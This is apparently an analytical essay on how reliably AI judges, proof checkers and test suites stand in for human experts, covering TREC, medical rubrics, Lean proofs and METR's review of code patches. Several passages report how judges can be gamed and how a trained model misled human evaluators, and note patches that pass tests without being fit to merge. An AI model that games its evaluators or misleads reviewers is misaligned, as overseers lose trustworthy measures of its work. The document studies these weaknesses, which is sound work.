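The next year's results were better for AI judges. The queries were now requests of several sentences, such as one about athletes' pay, inclusion and the business of sport. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared human assessors' grades on 22 requests with grades from a group of models that included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They call the automated scores a reliable substitute for manual ones for ranking whole entries.

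In their published scores, the same 20 entries came top under both methods, and none of them moved more than four places. Kendall's tau among these 20 works out at about 0.81, compared with 0.51 the year before. The entries, the judge and the number of passages counted in the score had all changed, so the improvement may not be due to better models. The overview describes no entry designed to exploit the judge, so the judge could still fail once developers optimise for it.

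In a separate task, the organisers and other teams submitted sets of automated grades for comparison with the assessors'. The best set reached only 34% agreement, with a kappa of 0.21. The overview defines agreement loosely, but it appears to be the share of passages to which the model and the assessor gave exactly the same grade, from 0 to 4. That measure treats a 3 instead of a 4 as no better than a 0, so grades with low agreement could still rank systems accurately. Agreement can also overstate how well a model grades, since another set reached 32% with a kappa of 0, which is no better than chance.

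An automated judge can also score systems too high even when it ranks them roughly correctly. In a task that involved writing answers with citations, GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, checked whether each cited passage supported the sentence that cited it. Its ranking of the entries was similar to the human assessors' ranking, but it gave one entry 0.50 for citation accuracy, while the assessors gave it 0.36. A company that used this judge to measure how often its chatbot's citations support its statements could overestimate the chatbot's accuracy.

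### Order, length and style

A developer can also exploit a judge without building it into the system, by giving answers the superficial features that the judge rewards. Arabzadeh and Clarke describe experiments in which a passage could get a better grade just by including a statement that it was relevant. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google published advice on auditing AI judges in October 2026, warning that they may favour longer answers, react to the order of the options, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, and overrate related models.

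Google's audit has three parts. Developers first run the judge several times on the same text to see whether its marks vary, which tests its reliability but not its validity. They then compare its verdicts with experts' verdicts, using a measure that corrects for chance, such as kappa. Finally, they use several judges, either giving each a single criterion or having different models mark the same answer.

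Order bias is the easiest bias to measure, because the order of two answers doesn't affect their quality. In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026) ran 8,000 blind comparisons of dictionary definitions and found that the judges chose the first definition 65.7% of the time. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues separately measure whether a verdict stays the same when the judge repeats the comparison, whether it stays the same when the answers are swapped, and whether the judge favours one position. The usual correction is to run every comparison in both orders and count it as a tie if the judge picks a different answer the second time, which doubles the number of judgements.

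Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer may be better. In another paper called *Judging the Judges*, Soumik had five models compare answers with expanded versions of the same answers and, as a control, with shortened, incomplete versions. Llama and two Gemini models preferred the expanded version, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. All five usually preferred a complete answer to an incomplete one, so they weren't choosing by length alone. A fixed penalty for length would correct some of these judges but make Claude Sonnet 4 worse.

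Formatting mattered more than order in Soumik's tests. Bias towards some styles, mostly headings and bullet points over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while bias from order was at most 0.04. Order may have mattered more to Piaget and colleagues' judges because good dictionaries define a word in much the same way, which leaves little else to choose by. Soumik also tried nine ways of reducing bias. The best combination raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the benchmark labels by 11.5 percentage points, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro were small enough to be due to chance.

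A judge's preference for its own writing is the hardest to establish, because a strong model may deserve the high marks it gives itself. A fair test needs an outside opinion of quality. In its simplest form, the calculation is

self-preference = (judge's mark − experts' mark) for its own answers − (judge's mark − experts' mark) for other models' answers

Self-preference is how much more a judge overrates its own answers than other models' answers, using expert scores as the baseline. A judge that gives its own answers 8.5 where experts give 8.0, and agrees with the experts on other models' answers, has a self-preference of 0.5, while a judge that overrates every answer by half a point has a self-preference of 0. *Play Favorites* (2025) used a statistical method to separate bias from quality on more than 5,000 expert-annotated answers, and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated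 their own answers and those of other models in their families. More capable models may not be fairer. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

Developers can also correct a judge's total without removing its biases. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project at the National University of Singapore, 14 models recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but were too ready to approve the rest. If people have labelled enough examples to show how often a judge passes good answers (a) and bad ones (b), the true share of good answers is

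q = (share the judge passes − b) / (a − b)

If a judge passes 96% of good answers, 50% of bad ones, and 82.2% of a chatbot's answers overall, the true share of good answers is (0.822 − 0.5) / (0.96 − 0.5), or 70%. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that a correction based on such error rates, using five human-labelled datasets, cut the largest estimation error to 1.2%. That was half the largest error of the best method for combining all 14 judges.

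This correction fails if the chatbot's developer then optimises for the judge. Suppose training teaches the chatbot a style that gets 70% of its bad answers past the judge instead of 50%. The judge now passes 88.2% of all answers, and the old formula gives 83% as the share of good ones, although the true share is still 70%. Only new human labels or some other outside check would show that b had changed.

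### Errors that judges share

Google suggests that disagreement between different models can reveal a failing judge without immediate human review. This works only if the models make different mistakes. For example, two AI judges might each judge 900 of 1,000 answers correctly, with a person correctly settling every disagreement between them.

| Share of the first judge's errors that the second repeats | Agreement between the judges | Answers the person sees | Errors nobody catches |
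|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 82% | 180 | 10 |
| 60% | 92% | 80 | 60 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 100 |

The second judge catches 90 of the first one's 100 errors if their errors are independent, and none if they fail on the same answers. The judges agree more often as the second catches fewer of the first one's errors, so a developer who looks only at agreement would choose the worst pair.

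Adding more judges helps little when their errors are correlated. If the errors of every pair of n judges have correlation ρ, the judges' average score is only as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 are thus only as precise as 1.8 independent ones. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This stops several nearly identical judges from outvoting a different one, but it can't reveal an error that every judge makes.

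Real models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong answers to a question with four options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a measure of shared mistakes that adjusts for each model's accuracy. They found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, and that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves.

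In search, a 2025 paper by Fröbe, Parry and colleagues states its finding in its title, *Large Language Model Relevance Assessors Agree With One Another More Than With Human Assessors*. According to Meng and colleagues, the paper also reports that judges built like UMBRELA favour search systems based on language models. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found the same bias.

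Some of the convergence may be harmless. As models improve, they stop making easy mistakes, and some of the remaining "errors" may be correct answers that a faulty answer key marks wrong. Shared errors can also become rarer even as they make up a larger share of the total. Two judges that are 90% accurate and repeat 40% of each other's errors are both wrong on 4% of answers, while two that are 98% accurate and repeat 90% are both wrong on only 1.8%. A supporter of the fallback view can therefore expect stronger judges to be better checks on each other. The danger is that a system optimised for both judges will produce more and more of the answers that both get wrong.

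### Hidden judges, outside judges and people

Organisers could keep the judge secret so that nobody can build it into an entry. Clarke and Dietz reply that teams could still approximate it, as their own entry did with a different prompt. But their entry used the same model as the judge, GPT-4o, so hiding the model as well might have given more protection. Changing the judge every year would make it harder to copy one judge's quirks, but would not help with errors that most judges share. It would also make scores from different years hard to compare unless the new judge regraded the old entries, which an AI judge can do more cheaply than human assessors.

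A judge from another model family avoids direct self-preference but may have biases of its own. Meng and colleagues had their re-rankers judge nine search systems: BM25, an old word-matching method, on its own and with each of the eight re-rankers. RankLLaMA-7B ranked its own system first and the larger RankLLaMA's second, while the larger model did the reverse. Judges from the monoT5 and RankLLaMA families ranked each other's systems just below their own and rated Rank1, a family of models that reason before answering, much lower. Some put Rank1 close to BM25 alone, although the smallest Rank1 system scored 0.40 and BM25 0.25 by the assessors' grades for 2019.

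The human grades were flawed too, because the assessors had never seen many of the passages that Rank1 placed near the top. Meng and colleagues think this made Rank1's score too low. Human grades can therefore be biased towards older kinds of system if those systems supplied the passages that people judged.

People can also be gamed, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators were when they approved most of a trained model's wrong answers about long texts. Human evaluation is protected mainly by developers' limited access to it. A developer can run an AI judge on millions of passages and build it into a search engine, but nobody can do that with NIST's assessors. A reward model removes much of this protection because it imitates human raters and a developer can run it as often as training requires. Human verdicts then remain a useful test only if they are new and the developer hasn't trained on them.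 The 2024 assessors' verdicts met both conditions, which is why they could show that the entry the judge ranked fifth belonged in 28th place.

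## Which expert judgements do automated evaluators get wrong in medicine and other professions?

Judging whether advice to a health worker is safe requires medical training, whereas most people can tell whether a passage answers a web query. Because experts' time is expensive, developers have the most to gain from automating expert evaluations, but these are also the evaluations where lay people are least likely to notice a mistake. One of the most detailed tests of automated evaluators comes from Rwanda, where patients often turn first to community health workers with limited training.

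### Eleven criteria in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) used 524 requests for clinical advice simulated by Rwandan community health workers. Language models and a local clinician answered each request, producing roughly 3,000 answers. Six general practitioners from a district hospital, with three to five years' experience, rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Each answer went to two of them, who rated it separately and then discussed any scores more than one point apart. Five AI judges graded the same answers using the same rubric, four worked examples and an instruction to ignore length.

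A judge matched the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its average mark lay within 0.2 points of theirs. The table's last column gives the factor by which the odds of a higher mark rose when an answer was one standard deviation longer.

| Evaluator | Criteria matched, of 11 | Main direction of error | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Mixed | 2.57 |
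| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Too harsh on 8 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Too lenient on 8 | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed | 1.98 |
| *Clinicians* | | | *1.20* |

A weighted average of Claude, Gemini and MedGemma matched the clinicians on five criteria. This may overstate the agreement, because the researchers fitted the weights to the same clinicians' marks. An equal-weight average of all five judges matched the clinicians on only one criterion.

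AI judges also match the clinicians' average more easily than their marks on individual answers. Agreement on individual answers, measured by kappa, averaged 0.22 between an AI judge and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two AI judges.

No judge or combination of judges matched the clinicians on demographic bias. The judges gave almost every answer full marks for avoiding it, while the clinicians marked some answers down. A lack of knowledge about Rwanda can't fully explain this, because the judges did not fail in the same way when scoring whether answers took account of local conditions. All the judges except GPT-5 were also too lenient about irrelevant content, but they were not similarly lenient about missing information.

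Four of the five judges did worse on the 108 questions in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. The gap between their average marks and the clinicians' grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5, 0.10 for Gemini and 0.05 for Claude, though Gemini's change could be due to chance. The gap shrank by 0.13 points for GPT-OSS and barely changed for the combined judges.

The clinicians earned $9.17 per response, while Claude, the most expensive judge, cost about 12 cents. Williams and colleagues think AI judges might be good enough to screen out grossly unsuitable models, but they also think "phasing out human expert evaluators completely would be premature". The judges were 2025 models, and their prompt didn't include Rwandan clinical guidelines, which might have narrowed the gap.

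The clinicians favoured answers by other clinicians (odds ratio 2.65) more strongly than any AI judge favoured its own model family. This preference is presumably measured relative to how the AI judges marked the same answers. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* reports that experts in a Rwandan study with 11 criteria rated models' answers 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than clinicians' answers.

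### When physicians write the criteria

AI judges look much better on HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 with physician-written criteria for grading a chatbot's replies. To test the automated grader, physicians marked whether replies met 34 of these criteria, such as those on emergency referrals and expressing uncertainty. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, 55% to 75% of the time. GPT-4.1's macro F1, a score that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight, was 0.709.

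Later checks gave mixed results. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 on the same 3,671 conversations, slightly above the physicians' 0.672. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, AI graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 on 52 of the English conversations, below the 0.728 that physicians scored against each other. The first result deserves more weight because its sample is far larger.

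Graders that agree equally well with physicians can still produce different scores. On these criteria, *MeditronFO* scores one OpenAI model 6.4 percentage points lower than OpenAI's published result, which used GPT-4.1 as the grader. Published scores are therefore hard to interpret unless the grader is named.

Williams and colleagues suggest that HealthBench's judges did better because its criteria are specific to each conversation and the grader only marks them as met or unmet. Specificity can't be the whole explanation, since the comparison with physicians used 34 criteria that recur across thousands of conversations. The yes-or-no format probably helped, because a five-point scale leaves more room for a judge to be harsh or lenient. The two studies also use different standards. HealthBench compares a model with individual physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases, while the Rwandan study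 compares average marks with those of clinicians who had discussed their disagreements.

A judge that is consistently too harsh may still be useful if researchers can correct its marks. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 score diagnoses for 300 South African hospital cases. The three models' average marks were lower than specialist panels' marks but ranked the diagnoses similarly. After a statistical correction, the averages matched or beat a second set of specialist panels on every measure.

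The models also did well on dangerous errors. Among diagnoses that the first panels considered risky, the models' combined score rated 4.2% as much safer, compared with 16.7% for the second panels. But the second panels re-marked only 30 diagnoses, so their figure is based on very few cases. The models also tended to make the same errors. Of the eight risky diagnoses that at least one model rated as much safer, five were rated that way by most of the models.

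The researchers gave both the models and the second panels the specialists' diagnosis and reasoning for each case. They therefore had to compare an answer with an expert's, which is much easier than working out what the expert would have said. This result supports automating the marking, but specialists still had to diagnose the 300 patients.

### Where judges match experts

Evidence from other professions helps to show which judgements AI judges get right. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) examines 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. Three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three language models rated the conversations on 21 dimensions, with about 50 conversations for each dimension. The table shows results for seven dimensions, with Gemini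 2.5 Pro as the judge. It reports weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts near misses less than large disagreements.

| What they rated | Judge and experts | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Exploring the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Validating the person's emotions | 0.63 | 0.39 |
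| Empathy, as a single overall rating | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Relevance | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.17 | 0.49 |

Across all 21 dimensions, the median kappa was 0.60 between the judge and the experts, 0.58 between two experts, and 0.33 between crowdworkers and experts. The comparison slightly favours the judge, because its ratings were compared with the median of three experts' ratings, which is steadier than one expert's rating. The judge did best on dimensions where a reader can point to the relevant words, such as a question or a piece of advice. It also tended to agree with the experts on dimensions where the experts agreed with each other.

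AI judges can also rank business advice much as experts do. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 business experts write 413 questions based on cases from their own careers. Two experts rated six models' answers to each question, which took around five hours per question. When DeepSeek v4-Pro rated the same answers, its rankings agreed more with those of individual experts (Kendall's tau of 0.47 to 0.51) than two experts' rankings agreed with each other (0.34 to 0.43). The judge's average scores put the six models in the same order as the experts' did.

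The correlation is probably higher because the judge's rankings contain less random variation than a single expert's. The judge may be assessing the answers well, or it may be consistently rewarding the general polish of stronger models, and the correlation can't distinguish between the two. Arnal and colleagues regard the higher correlation as an artefact of the judge exaggerating the differences between models, but tau depends only on the order of the answers, so exaggeration alone would not raise it.

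In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test covering many occupations, professionals compared pieces of work from their own fields, spending more than an hour on each comparison. An experimental automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, slightly less often than they agreed with each other (71%).

### Where judges fail

The judge in the empathy study had most trouble recognising when a reply dismissed someone's feelings. The experts considered "Yea, we all wish things were different" dismissive because it treats a personal trouble as one everyone has. Dismissive replies may be rare, which would lower kappa, but two experts still reached a kappa of 0.49 with each other on the same conversations. A reply can be dismissive, as it can be demographically biased, without containing offensive words.

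AI judges can also miss harmful advice. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgements with those of ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists on pairs of chatbot answers to 25 questions in each field. One dietitian objected that an answer for someone with diabetes did not make the dangers of a ketogenic diet clear. A psychologist objected to an answer that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4's explanations often omitted errors and dangers that the experts noticed.

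| Who chose the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts agreed | 64% | 60% |
| Two experts agreed | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay people agreed | 80% | 80% |

GPT-4's judgements were closer to those of lay people than to those of experts, which is a problem when evaluation is meant to catch what lay people miss. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that developers trained the model mostly on lay people's preferences. GPT-4 is now old, and newer models may do better.

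GPT-4 also tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, while the psychologists often preferred short answers that would not overwhelm an anxious reader. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert cut its agreement with the psychologists on clarity from 70% to 40%. That difference is only about three questions, but GPT-4's tendency to equate detail with clarity fits the Rwandan finding that automated judges are lenient about irrelevant content.

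Finally, DeepSeek ranked the business answers well but misjudged how good they were, a problem that also arose with citations at TREC 2025. It gave the best model, Claude Fable 5, 4.54 out of 5, compared with 4.14 from the experts, and the weakest, Mistral Large, 2.72, compared with 3.04. On the checklists experts had written for each question, it scored all six models lower than the experts did, by up to 10.6 percentage points.

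### Missing context and local knowledge

Some of these failures occur because the judge lacks information that the expert has. In one South African case, the specialists knew a stroke patient's age and thought that a younger patient needed different care, but the AI judges were not given the age.

People also judge less consistently without the relevant facts. Borgohain and Mariathas compared conversations that HealthBench's physicians had labelled by type of uncertainty. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement between physicians by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Supplying the missing facts should help both human and automated graders, but missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. In *ClinConsensus*, the hardest cases were often plausible answers that left something implicit, such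 as when to seek emergency care, so the grader had to decide whether a hint was enough.

Local knowledge may be missing from a model's training data because few people have published it. According to *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, models perform differently on African medical exam questions than on American ones, probably in part because diseases, symptoms and health services differ. A developer can supply some of this knowledge, for example by adding national guidelines to the judge's prompt. But many poorer countries lack comprehensive guidelines, so somebody would have to write them first.

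### Can experts put what they know into words?

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a face without being able to say how. A psychologist may sense that a reply will hurt a client before she can explain why.

The sociologist Harry Collins later distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge. The first is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, perhaps because they don't realise that others lack it. The second is bodily, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle, and matters little for grading text. The third is social, such as knowing when a joke is cruel. People learn it by living in a society, and it changes as the society does. Experts can write the first kind into a rubric, but they can't fully capture social knowledge that way, because no list of rules covers every situation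 or stays up to date.

However, a model may learn what nobody can write in a rubric, because language models learn from examples as well as stated rules, much as apprentices do. In the empathy study, Gemini was given only a short question and a few examples, yet it agreed with the experts on validating emotions more closely than the experts agreed with each other. Polanyi's argument is therefore a better objection to rubrics than to AI judges.

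In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue that people can learn to talk and judge like specialists without practising the specialty, but only by spending time talking with specialists, not just by reading the literature. If this also applies to models, an automated evaluator trained mostly on published text could learn the guidelines on ketogenic diets but not what dietitians tell each other about how patients misuse these diets.

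Such conversations are often private. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The team wanted to record real consultations between lecturers and teaching advisers, but gave up because recording could have discouraged lecturers from taking part and damaged their trust. Instead, the team had advisers chat with a simulated lecturer, and the advisers complained that the questions became repetitive. The resulting data came from real experts but left out much of what happens in a consultation.

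### When does an expert's intuition deserve trust?

When an AI judge disagrees with an expert, the expert may be the one who is wrong. In a 2009 paper, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the intuition of firefighters, set out when to trust an expert's intuition. They agreed on two conditions:

1. The situation must contain reliable cues to what will happen.
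2. The expert must have had long practice, with feedback good enough to learn those cues.

Firefighters and intensive care nurses often meet both conditions, while people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts do not. Experts can feel equally sure in either case, so their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Kahneman and Klein also noted that where cues are weak, a simple formula can beat experts because it uses the cues consistently.

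By these conditions, an expert may deserve trust on one criterion but not another. A psychologist sees at once whether a remark upsets a client, but may never learn whether her advice helped a year later. An executive seldom finds out what would have happened after a different decision. The business experts' low agreement with each other is consistent with poor feedback in their field. The study compared answers with experts' opinions, not business results, so a disagreement between DeepSeek and an executive is only weak evidence that DeepSeek was wrong.

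Experts also make simple mistakes. In the South African study, one of the severe errors counted against the AI judges arose because the specialists thought a diagnosis had left out tuberculosis when it was listed.

For some qualities, the right authority is the person who received the reply, not an expert. In one set of conversations, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. Crowdworkers matched those ratings better than the experts did on six of the nine dimensions, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. The researchers suspect that both crowdworkers and support-seekers inflated their ratings out of politeness, but only the support-seekers can say whether a reply made them feel understood.

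### Experts write the criteria, machines apply them

Supporters of the fallback view can accept that expertise is necessary but argue that experts need to supply it only once. After a doctor has listed the warning about ibuprofen and lisinopril as a criterion, even a model with no medical knowledge can check answers for it. HealthBench is good evidence for this division of labour. Written criteria help people too. The business experts' rankings agreed more when they were based on a checklist (a tau of 0.43) than when they were based on overall preference (0.34).

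A specific criterion catches only the errors its author foresaw. Suppose a chatbot warns the patient about ibuprofen but recommends naproxen, a similar drug that can interact with lisinopril in the same way. The answer meets the doctor's criterion but is still unsafe. She could add a criterion about related drugs. She could also write a general one, such as "recommends nothing harmful", which covers every case but shifts the need for expertise from her to the grader, who must then know pharmacology.

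Rubrics also need revision for new settings. Adapting HealthBench for Japan required clinicians to review the material. Even with written criteria, two physicians agreed on only 75.6% of the decisions in *JHealthBench-L*, so applying a rubric still requires judgement.

The team building the teaching chatbot tried to put expertise into a rubric in this way. The developers first drafted criteria from advice they found online, but thought them too generic. One developer guessed that an AI judge using them would be about a six out of ten, and that experts' input could raise it to nine. Pairs of teaching experts then revised the draft in three 90-minute workshops, where they also compared the judge's marks with their own opinions and tried out the chatbot.

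The experts made the criteria more descriptive, but their changes were mostly small. Several confused improving the criteria with judging the chatbot, and they couldn't see how new wording would change the judge's marks. One wanted more time to connect the criteria to their own work. People who can recognise good teaching advice therefore don't automatically know how to write a rubric, especially if they discover their criteria while grading, as people did in EvalGen's tests.

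Experts were also supposed to check the judge by grading whole conversations, but this was too tedious. The developers took over, believing they had learned from the workshops how the experts would grade. Szymanski and colleagues followed only one small team and did not measure how well the developers' grades matched the experts'. Still, the case shows that a team that values expert evaluation can stop using it because the experts have too little time.

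The developers also used the AI judge's marks to decide which criteria mattered. Their technical lead reasoned that a criterion might not be important if most of its scores were perfect. That reasoning depends on the judge being able to recognise failures. In Rwanda, the AI judges gave nearly perfect scores for avoiding demographic bias, and only the clinicians' marks showed that this criterion was worth keeping. The same rule would have removed it, even though it was the criterion the AI judges were most clearly getting wrong.

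## Where work can be tested or proved, what is left for human reviewers?

An AI judge has to interpret its rubric, so it can overlook a failure, as the judges in Rwanda apparently did with demographic bias. Proof checkers and test suites apply fixed rules instead, and anyone who runs them again should get the same result. A proof checker establishes that a theorem follows from its assumptions in every case, while a test suite covers only the inputs its author chose. Most of a scientific paper's content has no mechanical check.

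### How a proof checker works

Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough that a program can check them. Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. A textbook proves it in a line. If a = 2m and b = 2n, then

a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n)

In Lean, the proof has to supply everything behind that line:

1. the definition of "even", which is that a number is twice some whole number
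2. the whole numbers m and n that this definition provides for a and b
3. the rule that turns 2m + 2n into 2(m + n), which is a theorem with its own proof
4. the whole number m + n, which shows that a + b fits the definition too.

Every theorem a proof uses must itself be proved, back to a few axioms that mathematicians accept without proof. A small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed list of rules. If an AI system wrote 2(m + n + 1) by mistake, the kernel would reject the proof, however fluent the accompanying explanation.

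The mathematicians who referee papers for journals can't work this way. They skip steps that look routine, and they get tired. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

Some proofs are now too long for any referee to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge found with the company's AI, Claude, is 17 million lines long. Reading it at a line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days.

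The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. (Mathlib is the shared library that most Lean proofs build on.) Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) documents checks that the coding agent Claude Code helped run on the day of the release. The table combines the two accounts.

| Possible fault | Check | Who or what did the checking |
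|---|---|---|
| The code contains errors | Compile all 175,187 files again | Software |
| The proof relies on an extra assumption | List its axioms, which turned out to be Lean's three standard ones | Software |
| Somebody has altered the library | Compare 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies | Software |
| The kernel has a bug | Check the proof with other kernels, written independently | Software |
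| The code proves some other theorem | Compare its theorem with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis | Software |
| Mathlib's statement is not the Riemann hypothesis | Read the statement | Experts in Lean and number theory |

### What a valid proof leaves open

The last check in the table needs a person because Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by "the Riemann hypothesis". The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with the primes. Mathlib's statement is, roughly, that if the function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

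Some mistakes in a statement would be noticed because they make it impossible to prove. Without the clause about −2, −4 and −6, for example, the statement would be false. Mistakes that make a theorem too easy to prove are more dangerous. If a stray clause limited this one to zeros with an imaginary part below a trillion, a proof would still pass Lean's check, but it would establish only what mathematicians had already confirmed by computation.

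It helps when different people write the statement and the proof. Mathlib already contained the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The release also proves three theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function, but it supplies its own statements for those. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that examines the statements clause by clause, shows that two of them depend on a strict inequality ("greater than" rather than "at least"). With "at least", they would cover known zeros that break the rule. The page proves this in Lean, so software can help to test a statement as well as a proof if someone thinks of the right test.

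The fallback view is therefore very nearly right about correctness. People had to read twenty-odd lines instead of 17 million, and once experts have vetted a statement, it can be reused for every later proof. That reading is harder for some theorems than for others. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. No single formula expresses that claim. The official description of the prize problem requires a theory that satisfies axioms at least as strong as those in certain earlier papers, so experts have to judge whether a given set of axioms is strong enough.

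A committee of five outside experts reviewed the Yang–Mills proof and accepted it in November. Their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), also objects that the earlier human work behind the proof did not receive proper credit. A proof checker can't detect that problem, because a step is equally valid whoever thought of it first. Software could find earlier papers with similar arguments, but mathematicians would still have to agree on how much credit those papers deserve.

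A proof can also be valid without anyone understanding it. For 2027, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. Its programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee lets authors and reviewers use AI, so the rule is aimed at authors who don't understand their own papers, whatever tools they used. The video is a weak test, since an author could learn a script that a model wrote. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, but they would take far more of the reviewers' time.

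Understanding matters because mathematicians want ideas they can use elsewhere. William Thurston argued in 1994 that the aim of mathematics is to advance human understanding, and that proofs are one means to it. A model can write an explanation of a proof, perhaps a better one than the author's, but whether that explanation makes the proof clear depends on the reader.

Reviewers also have to judge whether a correct result is important. This was clear for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had wanted a proof for over 160 years, but a program can also generate endless valid theorems that interest nobody. STOC's public list for 2027 showed 1,665 submissions, about twice the usual number. Even if every proof were correct, the committee would still have to choose among them.

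### Code that passes its tests

In software, the corresponding question is whether a program that passes its tests is fit to use. Open-source projects publish their code and let anyone propose a change, called a patch. Maintainers decide which patches to merge into the official version. Coding benchmarks give an AI agent real problems from these projects and check its patches with the tests that came with the original human solutions.

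METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with a full review of the code in its 2025 *Research Update*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed all the tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its patches, and none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't do its main job correctly. The reviewers estimated that fixing a patch that had passed would take 26 minutes on average, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original developers had needed to do the tasks from scratch.

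Those reviewers did not maintain the projects. In March 2026 METR reported a larger study in which four active maintainers, from three projects, reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who or what had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them.

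METR used that 68% to allow for inconsistency among the maintainers:

adjusted rate = share of AI patches accepted ÷ share of merged human patches accepted

Suppose an agent's patches pass the tests on 70% of tasks and maintainers accept them on 34%. The tests then overstate the agent's success by 36 percentage points. But maintainers also turn down 32% of good human patches, and the adjustment assumes they would turn down the same share of equally good AI patches. Dividing 34% by the 68% acceptance rate for good human patches gives an adjusted rate of 50%, which reduces the overstatement to 20 points.

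The adjustment slightly overstates the share of the agent's patches that are good, because it assumes that maintainers never accept a bad one. If they accept one in ten of the bad patches that pass the tests, then the true share of good patches, g, satisfies 0.68g + 0.1(0.7 − g) = 0.34, which makes g about 47% instead of 50%.

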